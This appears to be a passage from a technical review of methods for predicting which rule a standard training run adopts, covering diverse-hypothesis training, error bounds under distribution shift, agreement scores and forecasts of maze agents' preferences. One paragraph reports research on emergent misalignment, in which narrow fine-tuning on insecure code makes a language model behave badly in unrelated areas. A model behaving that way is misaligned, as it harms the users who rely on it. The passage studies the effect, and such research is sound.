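One test of HyRe measured how well a reward model predicted which response people judged more harmless. Reweighting the model's heads raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fine-tuning the model on similar judgments reached 73.3%. Fine-tuning did much worse on judgments of helpfulness, at 32.1%, but the gap on harmlessness suggests that none of the mixtures of heads Lee and colleagues found captured that preference well.

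REALITrees had the same difficulty in a synthetic test where the labels followed a linear rule that small trees approximate badly. Every tree committee did worse than random selection, although REALITrees did better than the random forests.

The labels used to choose between two heads may not reveal that both rely on the wrong feature. With two classes, one head must be right on any picture where the two disagree. If the correct label depends on whether there is a fence, the animal head and the background head might each be right on about half of the labeled pictures, and DivDis would keep whichever scored slightly higher. The chosen head's accuracy is therefore worth checking, as well as its rank.

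Khanzadeh and colleagues measured how often this kind of error goes unnoticed. Their method edits a network's inputs or internal values where the hypotheses disagree, and discards those that predict the wrong result. When no permitted edit can distinguish the remaining hypotheses, the method certifies that they match the network. The certificate is valid if the true description was in the original set.

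They then tested three networks for which every hypothesis was wrong about the effect of one internal unit. The hypotheses all agreed about that unit, so there was no disagreement to prompt a test of it. With the widest range of edits, 97% of the runs that could change the unit ended with a false certificate. Twenty randomly chosen edits exposed 69% of these false certificates.

This is a reason to label some random inputs from the new setting, including ones where all the hypotheses agree. If the hypotheses share an error on 5% of those inputs, labeling about 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such error.

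## Whether the set found includes what a standard run learns

A diverse set can contain the rule someone wants and still lack the rule that ordinary training would produce. Comparing the set with many standard runs would show whether that rule is missing.

### Matching runs to hypotheses

A direct test has four steps:

1. Use a diversity method to produce a set of hypotheses, and fix the set.
2. Train many standard runs on the same labeled data, with new seeds.
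3. Collect inputs on which at least two of the hypotheses give different answers.
4. On these inputs, find the hypothesis that agrees most often with each run. Count it as a match if the agreement reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

Coverage is the share of runs that have a close match. Precision is the share of hypotheses that at least one run matches.

The third step keeps a run from counting as a match just because the hypotheses mostly agree. If they differ on only 10% of inputs, a run that gives the shared answer on the other 90% agrees with every hypothesis at least 90% of the time. But a run can also give a different answer where the hypotheses all agree, so some random inputs are worth checking too.

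Here is an invented example. The set contains the four rules from the cow example: the animal rule, the background rule, "cow only if cow and grass" and "cow if cow or grass". The test uses 50 pictures of cows on sand and 50 of camels on grass, with a threshold of 90%. Twenty standard runs fall into three groups:

| Runs | Agreement with animal rule | With background rule | With "cow and grass" | With "cow or grass" | Match |
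|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5% | 95% | 51% | 49% | background |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 95% | 5% | "cow and grass" |
| 3 | 46% | 54% | 56% | 44% | none |

Seventeen of the 20 runs match one of the four hypotheses, so coverage is 85%. The other three may use something nobody listed, such as the brightness of the picture. Two of the four hypotheses match at least one run, so precision is 50%.

A set can have high coverage just by being large. A set containing all 1,024 possible lists of answers for ten pictures would match every run exactly. But 20 runs could match at most 20 of those lists, so its precision would be at most about 2%.

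Both figures also depend on the number of runs. If 5% of runs learn a certain rule, a sample of 20 runs has a 36% chance of missing it, and missing it makes precision look too low. Coverage would be uncertain even if all 20 runs had a match, because a true coverage of 86% would produce that result about 5% of the time.

Even with high coverage, it would still be unclear which rule to expect. Before seeing the 20 runs, a person with the four rules would have had no reason to give the background rule a 70% chance. Predicting the rule requires a method for ranking the hypotheses as well as listing them.

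### The standard run inside D-BAT

The DivDis and D-BAT papers mostly evaluate a set by its best member, so they don't report coverage or precision, but some of their results are relevant to both.

Pagliardini and colleagues train the first D-BAT model in the ordinary way. That run is already in the set, so it would match perfectly and prove nothing. The test therefore needs new standard runs. If they all learn what the first model learned, coverage is 100%, but a single ordinary run would have predicted them just as well. D-BAT's later models can improve coverage only when standard runs differ, as with the maze agents, some of which found a yellow line through the red channel and others through the green.

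On the digit-and-vehicle pictures, D-BAT's second model learned to use the vehicle, while every standard run stayed at chance. Precision for this pair of models is therefore at most one half. The second model is useful to someone who wants a vehicle classifier, but it doesn't show what standard training is likely to learn.

### Twenty lines or two

DivDis doesn't include a standard run in its set, so a match with one would be more informative than it would be for a method that does. When the data are points in a square, a standard run gives the two coordinates equal weight and learns the diagonal boundary. This boundary lies within the range spanned by Lee and colleagues' 20 linear heads.

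So the 20 heads cover the standard solution, but with low precision. If they are evenly spaced over the 90 degrees of lines that fit, only two of them agree with the diagonal on at least 90% of the points in the two ambiguous quarters, which is a precision of 10%. Nothing about those two heads identifies them as the ones that ordinary training would find.

Most DivDis experiments use two heads, and on this task the two heads learn the horizontal and vertical boundaries. The diagonal cuts each ambiguous quarter in half, so it agrees with each head on half of the ambiguous points, which is no better than guessing. The two-head set has a coverage of zero, even though it includes the rule the researchers wanted.

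On the toy problem where independently trained models mixed three inputs, Lee and colleagues also trained DivDis with two, three and five heads. These heads came much closer to using one input each.

Suppose the three inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, each head uses the sign of a different input, and a standard run learns a mixture, the sign of their sum. On points where the heads disagree, the standard run would agree with any one head about 61% of the time, so none of the three would be a close match.

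Image classifiers often rely more on one cue than these toy models do, so their matches should be closer. For example, the digit head from DivDis should resemble an ordinary network on the digit-and-vehicle pictures. But real runs can be mixtures too. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, Lee and colleagues report an average accuracy of 60.5% for standard training. Half of the test pictures have a mismatched background. If the network classifies nearly all the matched pictures correctly, it must classify about 21% of the mismatched ones correctly and agree with a pure background rule on the other 79%. A perfect background head would therefore not count as a match at a 90% threshold.

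### How the added loss changes the sample

Diverse models fit the same labels as standard runs, but they are also trained with a disagreement loss, which changes which solutions are stable. Suppose two DivDis heads have both learned the diagonal. They agree on every unlabeled point, so their mutual information is 0.69. With a weight of 10, this adds 6.9 to a classification loss near zero, so training makes their predictions diverge.

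If one of the two heads stayed on the diagonal, zero mutual information would require the other head's boundary to be perpendicular to it, and that boundary misclassifies half of the training points. Among the lines that fit the training data, only the horizontal and vertical ones disagree with each other on half of the square. The two-head objective therefore excludes the standard solution. With 20 heads, not every pair can be independent, which is presumably why some heads end up near the diagonal.

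The heads resemble an ordinary model early in training, before they diverge. Saving a copy of the network at that stage, or adding a standard run to the set, would improve coverage with little extra compute.

In DivDis, the added loss also changes the shared body of the network during training, adjusting its features to help the heads differ. A head can therefore rely on a feature that would have been weak or absent after standard training. D-BAT models don't share a body, but every model after the first still trains under the penalty from the start. Benoit and colleagues showed that if the penalty is too strong for the unlabeled data, the second model can misclassify the training pictures, which a model from a standard run would not do.

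The high agreement scores that Benoit and colleagues found for diverse hypotheses come from networks trained on labels that follow the rule in question, so they don't show that standard runs would find those hypotheses too. A network may learn to recognize vehicles very reliably from labels that only vehicles explain, and still use the digit whenever both fit.

On the face photographs, where three cues each predicted the label perfectly, only networks trained to disagree relied mainly on age or gender. Using these networks to predict what standard runs learn would have greatly overestimated how many rely mainly on age or gender.

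### Studies that run part of the test

The matching step is already a standard diagnostic. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends labeling test examples separately according to each cue, then measuring a model's accuracy under each set of labels. Accuracy should be high for the cue the model learned and close to chance for the others.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, did this with many standard runs. They built training sets in which several cues predicted the label perfectly, and trained each of three architectures ten times per setup. With three classes, a single picture can sometimes indicate which of three cues a network used. For example, if a picture has the scale of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the color of class 3, an answer of class 2 suggests that the network used shape.

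On simple drawings, the candidate cues were color, scale, shape and orientation. The plain feed-forward networks and vision transformers followed color almost perfectly and were at chance (33.3%) on the other cues. If we treat the four cues as the set of hypotheses, coverage for these networks is close to 100% and precision is 25%. The third architecture, a convolutional network, also favored color but picked up some of the other cues.

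The networks could also learn the cues they had not used. When the researchers left color out of the competing cues, the networks used scale instead. The researchers got networks to use a less favored cue by training them on pictures where only that cue matched the label.

On face photographs, the networks generally relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age, but no cue dominated completely. None of the three could fully explain the networks' perfect accuracy on pictures where all the cues agreed, which Scimeca and colleagues took as a sign of another, unlabeled cue. The list of cues therefore didn't cover everything the networks learned, even though people had written it for a small and familiar kind of image.

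Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, used far more runs and no list of cues. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, stopping each when it first labeled every training example correctly. They identified each network by its list of answers on a test set and counted how often each list appeared. For comparison, they estimated how often networks with random weights that fit the training data would produce the same list.

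Some experiments sampled the two collections independently and compared the functions that appeared in both. Others started with the functions that training had found and calculated a probability for each. The second procedure can't reveal a gap in coverage, because every function it considers comes from a standard run. The test examples also came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the comparison provides little evidence about cues that can be told apart only in a new setting.

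For sequence models and agents, the available comparisons also start from rules that people wrote down. Examples are the small Transformers trained on strings of parentheses and the maze agents tested on colors and shapes. Some of the Transformers matched neither listed rule. None of these studies measured how well a set produced by diversity training covers what standard runs learn.

A natural test would be to fix the two reward functions that ACE found on CoinRun, train 100 standard agents with new seeds, and put them in levels with the coin in a random place. Researchers would need to compare where the agents end up rather than each action, since two agents can take different routes to the same coin. They would also need levels that separate the right end from the wall, so that an agent that seeks the wall doesn't count as a match for "go right".

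### Bounding the error of one given model

A related method estimates how wrong a trained model could be in a new setting. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first model on source data (the original setting) and disagree with it on target data (the new one). Unlike D-BAT's second model, which has to fit the training labels, the critic has to reproduce the first model's answers on source data, including its mistakes.

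Let ε_S(h, h′) be the share of source inputs on which two classifiers disagree, and ε_T(h, h′) the share of target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

If h′ is the true labeling rule, these disagreements are errors, so the model's target error is exactly its source error plus Δ. Nobody knows the true rule on the target data, so the method substitutes the critic. With *n_S* source examples and *n_T* target examples, the bound is

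target error ≤ source error + Δ(model, critic) + √[(*n_S* + 4*n_T*) ln(1/δ) / (2*n_S* *n_T*)],

with probability at least 1 − δ. The source error and Δ are measured on held-out samples, and the last term allows for chance variation in those samples.

Suppose a model gets 2% of source pictures wrong, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source pictures and 40% of target pictures. The discrepancy is 37 percentage points. With 5,000 pictures from each setting and δ = 0.01, the last term is 4.8 points, so the bound is 43.8%. The last term can be the largest of the three when samples are small. With 68 target pictures, the size of the smallest target sets in the study, it is at least 18 points.

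The bound assumes only that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because the critic is chosen to make the discrepancy large and the true rule is not. But apart from sampling terms, the condition is equivalent to the bound itself, so it can't be fully verified without target labels. The main reason to trust it is its record on past data.

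That record is good for most kinds of training. The researchers tested the method on 11 image datasets with δ = 0.01. The critics were linear classifiers that used either all the model's features or only its logits (the final scores for each class). The table shows how often the true error was no higher than the predicted error, and the average gap between the two in percentage points. ATC is an earlier method that estimates accuracy from a model's confidence.

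| Method | Bound held, most training methods | Average gap | Bound held, domain-adversarial training | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on all features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |
| ATC | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |

Domain-adversarial training makes a model's features look alike in the source and target settings, which also weakens the critic. A critic with discrepancy Δ can be turned into a classifier that tells source from target with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, so if no such classifier can exceed 60%, no critic can have a discrepancy above 20 points. The model's true error may still rise by more than 20 points. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from the condition before they measured it.

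### Better critics

Source and target data often overlap, and the critic then has to agree and disagree with the model on similar pictures. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, train another classifier to estimate how likely each target picture is to come from the target data rather than the source data. They weight the critic's disagreement by this probability, so a picture with a 20% probability counts one fifth as much as one with a 100% probability. In their tests, the resulting bounds were tighter and still reliable. The method also assumes that, where the two datasets overlap, the model errs no more on target data than on source data.

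In December 2025, Marchant and colleagues addressed a different problem with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss. It compares the score of the model's chosen class with the average score of the other classes, although disagreement only requires one other class to score higher. Suppose there are ten classes and a kind of picture is 80% as common in the source data as in the target data. Disagreeing on it raises Δ, so the best critic disagrees. But the old loss favors agreement whenever that ratio is above about 56%, so the critic finds too little disagreement and the bound comes out too low.

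The replacement is the −ln(1 − p) penalty, where p is the critic's probability for the model's answer. It found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of dataset shift and model. Its advantage grew when the researchers altered target images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. With half of the images altered, it beat both earlier losses every time. The old and new losses are equivalent for two classes, so the change does not affect a classifier that only distinguishes cows from camels.

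With either loss, the bounds still failed at rates above δ when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found failure rates at or below δ, but their check excluded domain-adversarial models. Marchant and colleagues included them, which may explain some of the difference.

### An error bound does not name the rule

Disagreement discrepancy avoids the matching problem because it applies directly to the model someone plans to use. But it only gives a bound on that model's error rate, and the bound can be 100% for both an animal classifier and a background classifier, as with D-BAT's worst-case limit.

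The critic doesn't show what the model learned either. It is trained to differ from the model as much as possible on the target data, so in a matching test it would be the worst match in the set. The critic also may not represent the true rule. A linear critic can use only the features the model already has, and if those contain nothing about animals, it has to disagree in some other way. The bound can still be valid, because the condition requires only enough disagreement, whatever the reason for it.

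A low bound can make the question less pressing. If the bound is 3% and the condition holds, the model matches the true labels on at least 97% of target inputs, whether it uses the animal or something that nearly always appears with the animal in those inputs. If the bound is 43.8%, the model might be wrong about almost every cow on sand or make scattered mistakes on every kind of picture, and someone would have to examine its answers to find out which.

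## Predicting which hypothesis a standard run adopts

To predict which rule a standard run will learn, someone with a list of rules also needs the probability of each rule, or at least a ranking. In the invented cow example, 14 of the 20 runs learned the background rule, 3 learned "cow only if cow and grass", and 3 matched none of the four rules. Someone with only the list might have given each of the five outcomes (the four rules and "something else") a 20% chance.

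A forecast's score is the average of −ln p over the runs, where p is the probability the forecast gave to what each run learned. Lower scores are better.

| Background rule | "Cow and grass" | Each of the other three outcomes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.61 |
| 70% | 15% | 5% | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.80 |

The last forecast favors the right rule but scores worse than a forecast of equal chances, because six of the 20 runs learned something else. So a ranking of the rules helps but can't replace probabilities. Agreement scores, curvature and cost comparisons give rankings, while latent policy gradients and repeated standard runs give probabilities.

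### Training twice on each rule

Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, use an agreement score to measure how consistently a network learns a labeling τ of some images:

AS(τ) = P[f(x; w₁) = f(x; w₂)].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two networks trained on the same labels with different seeds, and x is a random held-out image. If the two networks give the same answer on 4,150 of 5,000 held-out images, the score is 0.83. The calculation uses no held-out labels, so a high score shows only that different runs reach similar answers, which may be wrong.

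The animal rule and the background rule would get identical scores from matched pictures alone. Comparing them requires adding cows on sand and camels on grass, then training two networks with all the pictures labeled by animal and two more with the same pictures labeled by background. The prediction is that a network trained only on matched pictures will adopt the rule with the higher score.

Atanov and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on CIFAR-10. They used four labelings based on the original categories and ten that an algorithm had found by searching for high agreement scores. For each pair, they trained networks on the images where the two labelings agree and tested them on the images where they disagree. The networks followed the labeling with the higher score if it was higher by a large enough margin, and followed neither if the scores were similar.

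Benoit and colleagues report that accuracy on the original categories fell from roughly 80% to 20% when such a split replaced a random one. Since the two labelings always disagree on the test images, the networks matched the other labeling about 80% of the time. On CelebA, where the other labeling came from a network with random weights, accuracy on blond hair fell from 94% to 42%, so those networks matched neither labeling closely.

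This is direct evidence about standard runs, which makes it stronger than a general argument that networks favor simple rules. But the score has to come from the same kind of network as the run it predicts. Across labelings based on the CIFAR-10 categories, the scores of a ResNet-18 and a multilayer perceptron had a correlation of 0.8. When Atanov and colleagues included labelings found for the ResNet, the correlation dropped to 0.17. (Benoit and colleagues relied on such differences to build the task that reverses which architecture succeeds.)

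The score is also misleading when there is very little data. Networks trained on a few randomly labeled images agreed more than those trained on many, possibly because so little data had barely changed their initial weights.

A rule can score high even if no one would think of it. Atanov and colleagues labeled images by whether the green value of one fixed pixel was above a threshold. This labeling scored about 0.98, and a network learned it with 96% test accuracy, but a person looking at examples of the two classes would probably see no pattern. The score can rank such a rule only if something else proposes it first.

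### Diverse hypotheses all score well

Benoit and colleagues computed agreement scores for the hypotheses that D-BAT and DivDis found. On their CIFAR-10 task, the true labels scored 0.83, D-BAT's hypotheses 0.82 and DivDis's 0.81. A labeling that was correct on the training images but random elsewhere scored 0.63. The results for Waterbirds were similar:

| Labeling | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy |
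|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random labels on new pictures | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT, no pretraining | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| D-BAT, pretrained | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis, no pretraining | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| DivDis, pretrained | 0.86 | 81.3% |

The high scores make these hypotheses plausible candidates for what a standard run might learn, but the scores differ by only a few hundredths, which makes the hypotheses hard to rank. The score easily excludes random labelings, but D-BAT and DivDis don't return those. When two labelings had similar scores, Atanov and colleagues' networks followed neither.

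Benoit and colleagues scored even the pretrained hypotheses by their agreement with networks trained from scratch. If the standard run starts from pretrained weights, those scores apply to a different learner.

### Does training follow the steepest ridge?

Curvature might give a ranking before anyone trains a network to completion. Ridge Rider numbers its solutions by the curvature of the direction it followed from a saddle, and ordinary gradient descent near a saddle also favors the most negative curvature. Parker-Holder and colleagues give the standard derivation. If the starting weights are displaced from the saddle by aᵢ along eigenvector *i*, then after T steps of size α the displacement is

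aᵢ(1 − αλᵢ)ᵀ,

where λᵢ is the eigenvalue. The more negative λᵢ is, the faster the displacement grows.

How reliably the steepest direction wins depends on the gap between the eigenvalues and on the size of the starting weights. Suppose there are two directions, and a run adopts whichever displacement first reaches 1. With very small steps and eigenvalues −k and −1, the less steep direction wins only if

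|a₁| < |a₂|ᵏ.

If both starting displacements are random numbers between −0.01 and 0.01, the less steep direction wins about once in five million runs when k = 4 and about 30% of the time when k = 1.1. The curvature rank therefore predicts the winner almost certainly when k = 4 but only weakly when k = 1.1, although the two directions rank in the same order in both cases.

Recent theory confirms the ordering for some small networks. When the initial weights are tiny, training can move from one saddle to the next, so that long plateaus in the loss alternate with sudden drops. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that such a network learns the singular directions of a matrix one at a time, largest first. A direction with singular value σ becomes active at a time of about

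ln(1/ρ) / (2σ),

where ρ sets the size of the initial weights. With ρ = 0.001, a direction with σ = 2 becomes active at about 1.7 and one with σ = 0.5 at about 6.9. A run that stops at time 4 has learned only the first.

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) derives a similar order for a nonlinear two-layer network from the eigenvectors of a single matrix computed from the data, without following the training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts the order in which two-layer networks learn different frequencies when they train on modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock.

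These results predict the order in which a network learns, but that order does not always determine which hypothesis it finally adopts. The linear network learns the weaker direction later and uses both directions by the end of training. The first direction determines the outcome only if it fits the training data so well that little loss remains to drive further learning.

The results for small models are also largely unproven for ordinary networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. Many standard runs begin with pretrained weights or with weights too large for an argument that assumes small initial weights.

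Even a run that starts near a saddle can end somewhere other than Ridge Rider's first solution. Parker-Holder and colleagues' formula holds only while the displacement is small. After that, gradient descent follows the slope, while Ridge Rider keeps following its eigenvector.

In the tree task, Parker-Holder and colleagues reported what share of the solutions gradient descent found, but not which ones. A direct test would be to record each solution's curvature rank, do many standard training runs and count how often they reach the solutions with the lowest ranks.

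### Comparing what each rule costs

Another way to rank rules is to train a network to follow each one on purpose and see which network fits the original data more cheaply:

1. For each rule, train a network with extra examples or a penalty that only this rule satisfies.
2. Rescale the networks so that their weights have the same total size, or norm, and compare their losses on the original training data.
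3. Disturb the weights of each network and compare how much disturbance it tolerates before it misclassifies the training data.

If one rule has a lower loss at the same weight norm and tolerates more disturbance to its weights, a standard run should adopt it. Penalties on large weights favor solutions with a small norm, and gradient descent from small initial weights often does too. Noise in training tends to dislodge solutions that depend on exact weights.

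A classifier with two weights makes this concrete. Let the animal input be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the ground input be 3 for grass and −3 for sand. The classifier multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and answers "cow" if the total is positive. With a weight norm of 1, three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Weights (animal, ground) | Training loss | Smallest weight change that causes an error | Total for a cow on sand |
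|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only | (1, 0) | 0.313 | 0.32 | 1 (cow) |
| Ground only | (0, 1) | 0.049 | 0.95 | −3 (camel) |
| Mixture | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.041 | 1.00 | −2.5 (camel) |

The ground rule beats the animal rule on both measures, so the comparison correctly predicts that a standard run will label a cow on sand "camel". But the run learns neither pure rule. Gradient descent from zero weights learns the mixture, because every training picture pushes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 3. The mixture can differ from the ground rule on other pictures, such as a cow on pale, patchy grass (a ground input of −0.2, say), which the ground rule labels "camel" and the mixture labels "cow".

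Comparing hypotheses only by their lowest possible loss can also mislead, because training may not reach the lowest-loss solution. In the synthetic test by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, small networks used a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored complex features that were always right. The comparison would have wrongly favored the complex features. The opposite error is also possible, because a network deliberately trained to follow a rule may learn a version with higher loss than necessary. A poor result therefore doesn't prove that the rule has no lower-loss version.

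Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly in general". If the narrow solution were easy to reach, some training method should fit the examples equally well and do less damage elsewhere.

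*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a case by changing the learning schedule, which controls the size of the training steps at each stage. It tested 29 schedules on one model and one kind of training data. None combined a similar or lower training loss with better behavior in other areas.

That fits the idea that the narrow solution is worse on loss, norm or stability, but it doesn't compare the solutions on those measures. All 29 runs used the same model and data, and changing the step size may be a poor way to search for a narrow solution. A run trained deliberately to stay narrow would show whether such a solution exists and, if so, how it compares on loss, norm and stability.

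### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young predict an agent's choices from a description of its training. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training changes those numbers.

They applied it to 298 maze agents. Each agent trained to reach an object of one color and shape, and many then trained on a second object. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded how often it reached each object first or reached neither. The pairs included a color and two shapes that had never been training goals.

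In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and its shape. The agent chooses an object with probability proportional to e raised to its value, and "neither" has a value of zero. A matrix S describes how quickly training changes each feature's value and how much training on one feature affects the others. More salient features grow in value faster.

Training raises the value of the goal object towards a target of 1/τ, where τ is a setting that controls how imperfectly the simulated agent pursues its goal. Without a distractor, the ten numbers *w* end at

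w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ,

where w₀ is their starting point and φ marks the features of the goal. This is a projection, meaning the smallest change to *w* that gives the goal its target value.

Suppose one shape has a salience of 2 and one color has a salience of 1. The start is zero and the target value is 5.

1. Sᵀφ is (2, 1), and its squared length is 5.
2. The fraction in the formula is 5/5 = 1, so w = (2, 1).
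3. Multiplying by the saliences again gives a value of 4 for the shape and 1 for the color.
4. An object with the same shape in a new color is worth 4. An object with the same color in a new shape is worth 1. The agent chooses the shape match over the color match with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or about 95%.

If "neither" is also possible, the probabilities are about 93.6% for the shape match, 4.7% for the color match and 1.7% for neither. Both goals fit the training, so just listing them as hypotheses would not provide this forecast.

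The same agent could next be trained on the old shape in a new color, also with a salience of 1. The object already has a value of 4 from its shape, so training has to add only 1. Applying the formula again gives values of 4.8 for the shape, 1 for the old color and 0.2 for the new one. The agent should then choose an object in the old color over one in the new color 69% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the new color. Brown and Young found that real agents also kept values from the first stage, and that a feature shared by both goals limited the value of the new one.

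The full model has 57 fitted parameters, 55 of which are entries of S. The fitted strength of the cross was about twice that of red and more than five times that of black, which was also the color of the maze walls.

### How good the forecasts were

Brown and Young scored the forecasts by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect forecast. They compared the full model with one that ignores the order of the two stages, one that uses only the last stage, and equal chances for all three outcomes. The table shows the average loss on training histories left out of the fitting, and the loss on two-stage agents when the fitting used only one-stage agents:

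| Forecast | Histories left out | Fitted on one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Order of stages ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The transfer from one stage to two is the most impressive result, because the model's training data included no two-stage runs. Its loss was about half that of assigning equal probability to every hypothesis. Information about both stages improved the predictions much more than information about their order.

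Some of the remaining loss comes from the assumption that an object's value is a simple sum. Even when Brown and Young fitted separate feature values to each agent's choices, the loss was 0.125 on the full data.

The paper also reports a figure of 89.7%, which measures whether an agent's preferences are coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's own comparisons, then used the scores to predict which object the agent chose more often in the remaining quarter. This test requires the trained agent and doesn't measure how well the agent's training history predicts its choices.

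When forecasting from training history, the model picked the right object in 87.7% of comparisons. The figure fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young removed the "neither" outcome and rescaled the other two. Both figures exclude near-ties and come from the data they used for fitting.

Each agent trained with a single seed, so the study can't show how much two agents with the same history differ. Brown and Young argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this. But the 96 two-stage agents that trained without distractors started as copies of 12 one-stage agents. If one of the 12 had an unusual preference because of its seed, its eight copies could inherit it, and a chance result would count as a successful prediction in the transfer test. Seeds did matter for the maze agents trained to reach a yellow line.

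The method also has to be fitted to trained agents before it can make predictions about new ones. A user needs agents with the same architecture, a list of the features that might matter, and tests on pairs of objects that separate those features. A user who listed only color and shape would not learn from the method that an agent had learned to go to the nearest corner.

### Sampling more standard runs

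The simplest way to predict which hypothesis a standard run will adopt is to do many such runs and count how many adopt each hypothesis. This requires no theory of inductive bias, and it gives probabilities. If 35 of 50 runs learn the background rule, its estimated probability is 70%, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

Rare outcomes are the weak point. If a run has probability p of learning some rule, then n independent runs all miss it with probability

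(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.02 and n = 50, the chance that no run learns the rule is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A 95% chance of seeing the rule at least once requires 149 runs. It requires about 1,500 runs for an outcome as rare as a strong preference for the gem, which one of 512 white-line agents showed. Even when none of 50 runs learns a rule, its true probability could still be nearly 6%.

A diverse set of hypotheses can't forecast how often runs adopt a rare rule, but it can supply the inputs that reveal the rule when a run does adopt it. If all the test pictures show cows on grass, even 1,500 runs will look the same, whichever rule they learned.

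A sample of runs also describes only the training procedure that produced it. A new architecture, pretraining method or dataset requires a new sample, and for a very large model even a second run may cost too much. Training the same kind of maze agent 298 times would give the frequency of any preference to within about three percentage points, with less than a 0.3% chance of missing an outcome that has a probability of 2%. Brown and Young used the same number of runs to cover many different histories. Their model can predict outcomes for histories that nobody has tried, but they have only one run to check its prediction for each agent.
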